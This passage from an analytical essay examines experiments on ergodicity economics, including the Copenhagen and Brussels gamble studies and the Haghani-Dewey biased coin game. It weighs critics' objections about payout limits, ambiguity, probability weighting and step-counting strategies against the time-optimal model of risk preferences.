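The students without a clock are a problem for the time-optimal model because they could see the factors and had plenty of time, yet did not choose the gambles that make wealth grow fastest. In a blog post about the experiment, Vanhoyweghen reports that under multiplicative dynamics they were close to indifferent between the safer and the riskier gambles, as people with linear utility would be. Vanhoyweghen's explanation is that economics courses had taught them to calculate expected values. The prizes may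 also have encouraged risk-taking, since only the top six of 81 students won anything.

### Betting on a biased coin

In an older experiment, described in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They told everyone that it came up heads 60% of the time. Players chose how much of their balance to stake on either side and kept what they had at the end, up to $250. They learned about this limit only when they came close to it. Most were economics or finance students or young finance professionals.

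Because the stake can be a share of the balance, the game has multiplicative dynamics. As in the earlier example with 60% tips, Kelly's rule is to bet 20% of the balance every time. In simulations, steadily betting between 10% and 20% gave about a 95% chance of reaching the limit.

| Result | Share of players |
| --- | --- |
| Reached the limit | 21% |
| Lost practically everything | 28% |
| Bet the whole balance on one toss at least once | 30% |
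| Bet on tails at least once | 67% |

The average bet was 15% of the balance, which Skjold and colleagues call relatively close to the optimum. A person who always bet 15% would have an η of about 1.3, not far from logarithmic utility. But the average doesn't show that few players bet steadily. Many alternated between betting too little and too much, and some doubled up after losing.

Very large bets on heads can be reasonable. Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, shows that a player with logarithmic utility should bet more than Kelly's share if they also count wealth outside the game. For a single toss, a player with $25 in the game and $100 elsewhere would bet 20% of $125, which is the entire $25. Outside wealth can't explain the bets on tails. Three-quarters of the players who answered a question about the coin afterwards said they believed it favoured heads, and those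 who often bet on tails were more likely to do so after a string of heads.

The experiment had no additive version of the game, so it can't show whether players adapted to the dynamics. But it shows that financially educated people often play a simple multiplicative game badly. Only five of the 61 players had heard of Kelly's rule, and in later interviews players found the idea of betting a constant share surprisingly unintuitive.

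### Evidence from other groups

Skjold and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies of risk-taking that controlled the dynamics, the 2021 experiment and the Brussels one. None of the three studies is fully independent of the theory's supporters. All five people who wrote the 2026 paper, including Peters, signed the reply by Hulme and colleagues defending ergodicity economics against Ford and Kay, as did two of the four Brussels researchers. Hulme also worked on the 2021 experiment. Preregistration limits how much a team's expectations can influence the analysis, but it doesn't affect which gambles and rival models the team chooses to test.

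In *The Time Importance for Prospect Theory*, do Nascimento (2019) studied a related question without changing the dynamics, asking 67 psychology students in Brazil about extreme hypothetical stakes. All but one would rather lose half of everything they owned than toss a coin for all of it, and 64 preferred a certain $10 million to a 5% chance of $200 million. do Nascimento concludes that people think of such gambles as repeated and choose the option with the better average over time. However, someone with a fixed η of 1 would also give the majority answer to both questions, so the results don't favour the time-optimal model over isoelastic utility.

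Research on how people perceive multiplicative growth poses a more serious challenge. In *Hidden skewness*, Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016) asked participants for the most likely final value of an asset that starts at 100 and either gains 70% or loses 60% in each of 12 periods, with equal chances. Participants could win €20 for a close answer. The correct answer is about 10, because a gain and a loss together multiply the value by 1.7 × 0.4 = 0.68. Of 63 participants, 87% gave a higher number, and half gave one above 120. Someone who treats the percentages as fixed amounts, adding 70 or subtracting 60 each time, would answer 160.

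Experience helped only a little. In a version with five rounds and feedback after each, 86% of participants still overestimated the asset's median value in the last round. The error became much less common when the researchers showed participants how the possible values develop over the first two periods.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues argue that people can maximise growth without being able to forecast it, because they only have to judge the next step correctly. That is mathematically true, but a growth maximiser who mistook factors for fixed amounts would use linear utility in both sessions. The Copenhagen participants evidently did not, since their η was near 1 in the multiplicative session. They may have learned the difference between factors and fixed amounts by watching their balance change 135 times before making any gambles, or been cautious for a reason unrelated to growth.

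## Judging whether the comparison was fair

The critics object that the analysis did not properly test whether expected utility and prospect theory could predict the Copenhagen participants' behavior. They do not deny that the participants became more cautious when wealth changed multiplicatively.

### Utility of what?

In the 2021 experiment, people received money only after the computer had applied ten of their gambles to the day's balance. Doctor and colleagues argue that expected utility should apply to this final payout. The 2021 study instead applied it to each choice separately, as if its outcome were the only one.

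Meder and colleagues reply that keeping track of expected wealth from one choice to the next is computationally implausible, because it requires combining all the possible outcomes of every earlier choice. Doctor and colleagues agree that no participant could do the full calculation. Lawson adds that participants would need to know how many choices were coming, and that even then, working backwards from the last choice would be too much computation for most supercomputers.

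With isoelastic utility, much of this work is unnecessary. Under multiplicative dynamics, final wealth W is the starting balance x₀ times ten factors. If the tosses are independent and η is not 1,

E[W^(1−η)] = x₀^(1−η) × E[r₁^(1−η)] × … × E[r₁₀^(1−η)].

Each choice affects only its own term, so the person can make each one separately, using the same η as for a single gamble. The same holds for η = 1, where the product becomes a sum of logarithms.

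Under additive dynamics the other gambles do matter. A participant who always took the better gamble in the main pairs would gain about 55 kroner per gamble, or roughly 500 from the other nine. If that gain were certain, someone with logarithmic utility would judge the tenth gamble from a wealth of 1,500 kroner instead of 1,000, and an analysis that used 1,000 would find an η of about 0.67. Uncertainty about the other nine gambles would raise that estimate. So with a fixed η over final wealth, linear utility gives an estimate of 0 under both dynamics, and logarithmic utility gives at least 0.67 under additive dynamics and 1 under multiplicative dynamics, so neither produces a rise from 0 to 1.

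The payout limits change this answer. The experimenters paid at most 2,000 kroner per day and never less than zero. Suppose a participant with 1,000 kroner wants only the highest expected payout and can toss the coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. They would accept one toss, because its expected payout is 1,050 kroner, but refuse ten in a row. Ten tosses are attractive only because of rare, very large wins, and the limit cuts those to 2,000 kroner, which leaves an expected payout of 853 kroner.

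The Copenhagen gambles have the same property. Ten of the best images would turn 1,000 kroner into about 3.2 million, and if people choose at random, about a third of final balances exceed the limit. One wide gamble multiplies the balance by 2.239 or 0.447, and one narrow gamble multiplies it by 1.496 or 0.818. With nine other random outcomes still to come, the expected payout is about 1,095 kroner with the wide gamble and 1,140 with the narrow one. Someone whose utility is linear in the payout would therefore choose the narrow gamble, as a growth maximiser would. On the additive day, the floor and the ceiling are equally far from 1,000 kroner, and their effects roughly cancel.

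The table shows the η that would describe this person's choices between small gambles if an analyst ignored the limits.

| The other nine choices | Additive day | Multiplicative day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| made at random | 0 | 1.0 |
| always the better gamble | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The group estimates in 2021 were 0.15 and 1.15, so the payout limits could produce the entire rise in someone with one fixed utility function and no interest in long-run growth.

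Whether the limits affected choices depends on what participants believed. The payment instructions that Meder and colleagues quote mention no limit, so participants may not have known there was one, though few volunteers would expect a research centre to pay out millions. The starting balances could be used to check. If the limits mattered and the other choices were random, this person's η on the additive day would be about −0.2 with a starting balance of 572 kroner and 0.5 with 1,428 kroner, because a person near the upper limit has little left to win. The time-optimal model predicts no such difference. The test would be weak with only eighteen people, but it would need no new data.

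A new experiment could improve on this by counting only one choice toward the payout. The limit would then hardly matter, so anyone with a fixed utility of the payout should show nearly the same η in both sessions. If people instead respond to the dynamics they have learned, η should still rise.

In the 2026 experiment every choice counted, but participants couldn't spend their points until the end. Always choosing the higher expected value in the additive session would earn more than 4,000 points on average over 160 choices. Someone with logarithmic utility who took those future earnings into account would treat the first few gambles almost like a risk-neutral person, but would show an η of 1 in the multiplicative session. The danger of ending in debt counteracts this effect, and the researchers' controls on wealth may too, so only a simulation of the full design could show how much η would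 rise from the additive to the multiplicative session.

The last choices of each session are more revealing. When one gamble remains, its outcome is the final payout, so a person with a fixed η must use the same η under both dynamics. Skjold and colleagues found the rise in both halves of the session, but the second half begins with 80 choices left. Analysing only the last five or ten choices would be a much sharper test, especially if the screen showed how many were left.

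### Caution about things that are hard to judge

Doctor and colleagues suggest a second explanation. People are bad at judging exponential growth, so participants may have been less sure what the multiplicative gambles would pay. Ambiguity aversion (a dislike of unknown probabilities) or a dislike of complicated options could make them more cautious in the multiplicative session without any change in utility.

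However, uncertainty can turn a participant against the wide gamble only if it lowers that gamble's value more than the other's. Both gambles in a pair consist of learned images, so if a participant fears that every factor is 5% lower than they remember, both gambles lose 5% of their value and the ranking stays the same.

Pessimism about the size of each change can make a participant with linear utility look like a growth maximiser. At a balance of 1,000 points, this participant prefers a gamble between ×1.446 and ×0.649, worth 1,047.5 points on average, to a narrower one between ×1.184 and ×0.841, worth 1,012.5. If they treat every gain as 20% smaller and every loss as 20% larger, the averages fall to about 968 and 978, so they choose the narrower gamble. In this example, pessimism of just over 15% is enough to change their choice.

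Ambiguity explains the caution less well on other pairs. One pair offers a wide gamble (×2.164 or ×0.427) and a narrow one (×1.446 or ×0.649). A growth maximiser slightly prefers the narrow gamble, but the 20% pessimist values the wide one 154 points higher and would need pessimism of about 53% to switch. If this kind of ambiguity caused the caution, participants should have taken the wide gamble nearly every time. One could check the 2026 data to see whether they did.

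The learning checks count against the ambiguity explanation, though less than they seem to. People told the images apart about equally well in both of the 2026 sessions, and Meder and colleagues cite a partial replication from 2019 in which Hjortsberg found no strong evidence of a difference, even with a fifth of the learning time. But a person can pass such tests by knowing only the order of the images. Choosing between a wide and a narrow gamble also requires some idea of how far apart the images are in value, and someone could be much less sure of that in one session than in the other.

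When the researchers removed some of the ambiguity by showing the balance, the group's multiplicative η changed little, from 1.15 in 2021 to 1.06 in 2026. This is better evidence, and it means doubt about the balance was probably not the main cause, although doubt about the images may have remained.

The Brussels experiment fits the critics' account fairly well. Students could see the actual factors, and those without a time limit showed little of the caution that growth maximisation requires. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues attribute the extra caution of students with a time limit to growth-seeking intuition, but a time limit makes any judgement harder, and a dislike of difficult gambles would produce the same caution.

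To separate the two, an experimenter could run the Copenhagen task with the possible new balances printed under each image, so that participants choose between "1,446 or 649" and "1,184 or 841". If η still rises by about 1, ambiguity about the images isn't the reason. Asking participants after the learning phase what each image does and how sure they are would also help.

### The missing probability weights

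Meder and colleagues fitted prospect theory without probability weighting. Doctor and colleagues say that this model is expected utility with an unusual three-parameter utility function, not prospect theory, and that weighting matters even when all probabilities are equal.

Each side is right about a different case. If people evaluate changes in in-game wealth, the probability weights combine with the loss-aversion and sensitivity parameters. If people evaluate final payouts, nobody can lose, so the loss-aversion parameter λ drops out. The better outcome then has weight w(½) and the worse one has weight 1 − w(½).

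Doctor and colleagues illustrate this with two gambles that both have an expected value of 50, an even chance of 90 or 10 and an even chance of 60 or 40. A person with a linear value function who gives the higher payoff the 1992 weight of 0.421 values the first gamble at 43.7 and the second at 48.4, and so looks risk averse. An analyst who ignores the weight would attribute this caution to the curvature of the utility function.

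For the Copenhagen gambles, though, the fitted λ can do most of the work of the missing weight. Suppose the wide gamble wins ΔG more than the narrow one if it goes well and loses ΔL more if it goes badly. With a straight value function, a person who weights final outcomes takes the wide gamble when

w(½) × ΔG > (1 − w(½)) × ΔL.

A loss-averse person without weighting takes the gamble when ΔG > λ × ΔL. The two conditions are identical if λ = (1 − w(½)) / w(½), so a weight of 0.421 has the same effect as a λ of about 1.38. Meder and colleagues allowed λ to range from 1 to 5, which covers every w(½) from one sixth to one half. This leaves out people with weights above one half, who would like the wide gambles. It also leaves out any effect of the money already accumulated, which seems a more serious omission, since Doctor and colleagues say this effect cannot be ignored.

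A fixed probability weight, w(½), can't explain the rise in η. A person with a linear value function would need a w(½) above 0.49 in the additive session and below 0.24 in the multiplicative session to choose like a growth maximiser in the pairs from 2026 with the most extreme switching points.

Applying the theory to the whole day's payout also introduces small probabilities. The chance that all ten tosses go well is 1 in 1,024, and the 1992 formula gives it a weight of about 1.4%, although the formula is unreliable for chances this small. Without a payout limit, the extra weight on very large winnings should make people take more risk under multiplicative dynamics, but they took less.

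In *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, Quiggin, the economist who introduced rank-dependent weights, sees some common ground between the two approaches. People who repeatedly take a small risk of an extreme outcome will very probably experience it eventually, which is a reason to give such outcomes extra weight. Researchers can't tell from fifty-fifty gambles whether people do this, but they could find out, and fit the weights, by running the same two sessions with probabilities of, say, 10%, 50% and 90%.

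### Unequal freedom to change

Of the three models compared in 2021, only the time-optimal model allowed a person's η to differ between sessions. An obvious alternative is isoelastic utility with a free η in each session and no prediction about the group means. Both teams fitted such a model to measure η, but neither included it in the model comparison.

The published estimates from 2026 give a rough idea of how it would have done. The prior spread the group's mean η evenly from −4 to 5, giving every value a density of 1/9, or 0.11. If the uncertainty in the estimates is roughly normal, the density after seeing the data is about 2.4 at the predicted value of 0 and 1.85 at the predicted value of 1. These two values are therefore about 22 and 17 times more plausible than before. Multiplying the two ratios gives a Bayes factor of around 360 for the time-optimal model over the more flexible model.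 With a prior from −1 to 2, it would be about 40.

That is respectable support for a theory whose numerical predictions were specified in advance. But it is far smaller than the same model's 10^121 against a fixed η, and the less constrained rival would have done nearly as well in that comparison.

The weak time-optimal model, which predicts only a rise, doesn't fully fill the gap. Skjold and colleagues fixed the distribution of the rises in advance instead of estimating it from the group, so the model is penalized for its vagueness again with every participant.

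The comparison also leaves out a version of prospect theory with separate parameters for each session. A loss-aversion parameter λ of 1 would suit the additive session, and a higher λ could produce caution in the multiplicative session. This version couldn't match a growth maximiser's choices perfectly. A growth maximiser prefers a gamble of ×1.446 or ×0.649 both to one of ×2.164 or ×0.427 and to one of ×1.006 or ×0.841. With a straight value function, the first preference requires a λ above 3.2 and the second requires a λ below 2.3. The model might still come close when choices are noisy, but it would have to be fitted to the data to find out.

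### People who count steps

The most troublesome rival may be a simpler one, in which participants choose by the rank of the images. In 2021, the additive images were equally spaced in kroner and the multiplicative images in logarithms. If the images in each set are numbered from −4 for the worst to +4 for the best, a participant could add the two numbers in each gamble and choose the gamble with the higher total.

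On the additive day, the gamble between +428 and −428 scores 0 and the gamble between +107 and −214 scores −1, so this participant takes the wider gamble. On the multiplicative day, the gamble between ×2.239 and ×0.447 scores 0 and the gamble between ×1.496 and ×0.818 scores 1, so they take the narrower one. Because of how the outcomes are spaced, their choices match linear utility on every additive pair and logarithmic utility on every multiplicative pair. The 2021 choices therefore cannot be used to distinguish this participant from a strict growth maximiser, even though the participant need not know anything about growth or even how much each image is worth.

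The less regular amounts used in 2026 help only partly. Of the 126 pairs in each session, the step counter makes the same choice as the growth maximiser on 92 and has no preference on the other 34. Counting steps is a natural shortcut for somebody with 2.2 seconds to decide, and the learning test rewarded people for knowing the order of the images.

Counting steps is close to a version of prospect theory with a proportional reference point, in which doubling one's money is as large a gain as halving it is a loss. For this to work, the person has to think in ratios or steps rather than percentages. At any given balance, percentage changes are proportional to changes in kroner, so a power value function ranks the gambles the same way with either measure.

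This version could account for two findings that the strict time-optimal model does not predict, without any parameter changing between sessions. If α is 1 and λ is slightly above 1, people are a little more cautious than a growth maximiser under both dynamics, which matches the group estimates in both experiments. If λ also differs between people, those who are more cautious in one session will be more cautious in the other, as Skjold and colleagues found.

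The 34 tied pairs in the 2026 data could already separate step counters from growth maximisers. In one pair, the choice is between a wide gamble of +440.5 or −305.5 and a narrow one of +210.5 or −144.5, and the wide gamble gains 34.5 points more per round on average. In another, the choice is between a wide gamble of ×1.446 or ×0.649 and a narrow one of ×1.184 or ×0.841, and the narrow gamble's growth rate is about 3 percentage points higher per round. Step counters would split evenly on both pairs, while growth maximisers would choose the wide gamble in the first and the narrow one in the second.

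A new experiment could separate a growth maximiser from a step counter on many more pairs of gambles by changing the spacing of the additive images. Each image could add or subtract the amount that one of the 2021 factors would at a wealth of 1,000 kroner, giving a range from −553 to +1,239. A gamble of +1,239 or −553 would then gain 343 kroner per round on average, and one of +496 or −182 would gain 157, so a growth maximiser would take the first. A step counter would still score the first 0 and the second 1, so it would take the second.

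### What a failure of fixed utility would refute

Ford and Kay argue that proponents of ergodicity economics misunderstand how utility theories work, and that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory. Hulme and colleagues read this critique as a claim that the two theories are equivalent. They cite laboratory experiments as evidence against that claim, because the time-optimal model made different predictions and succeeded. But if both sides accept that the theories differ, showing a difference can't settle their dispute. The important question is which version of expected utility failed.

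The version of expected utility in the experiments assumes that utility is stable, that it applies to in-game wealth, and that people judge each choice separately. The rise in η is very strong evidence against this combination, but it can't show which assumption is wrong. The participant who maximises a limited payout violates only the last two. Doctor and colleagues add that economists have known since Allais that expected utility fails as a description of behaviour, so another failure would not overturn economics. They think the two approaches "should not compete but should collaborate", because the task involves both dynamics and uncertainty.

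In *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*, Peters and Hulme make a more general case for the time-optimal model. A person with linear utility who keeps accepting the 1.5/0.6 coin will almost certainly end up with less money, and therefore less utility, than one who refuses. They argue that expected utility theory defeats its own purpose unless people's utility functions match the dynamics. This claim is about what a strategy leads to over an unlimited number of rounds, so no record of left and right choices can confirm or refute it. Samuelson's objection also applies to it.

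In *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, Rao proposes a more useful way to tell the theories apart. Expected utility theory distinguishes one gamble from a sequence that the person can't leave. The growth rule, as Rao understands it, treats both as if they went on forever. With a payout limit of 2,000 kroner, someone who maximises the expected payout accepts one toss of the 1.5/0.6 coin and refuses ten, while a growth maximiser refuses both. An experimenter could offer people that choice, tell them the limit, and see how many answer differently for one toss and for ten.
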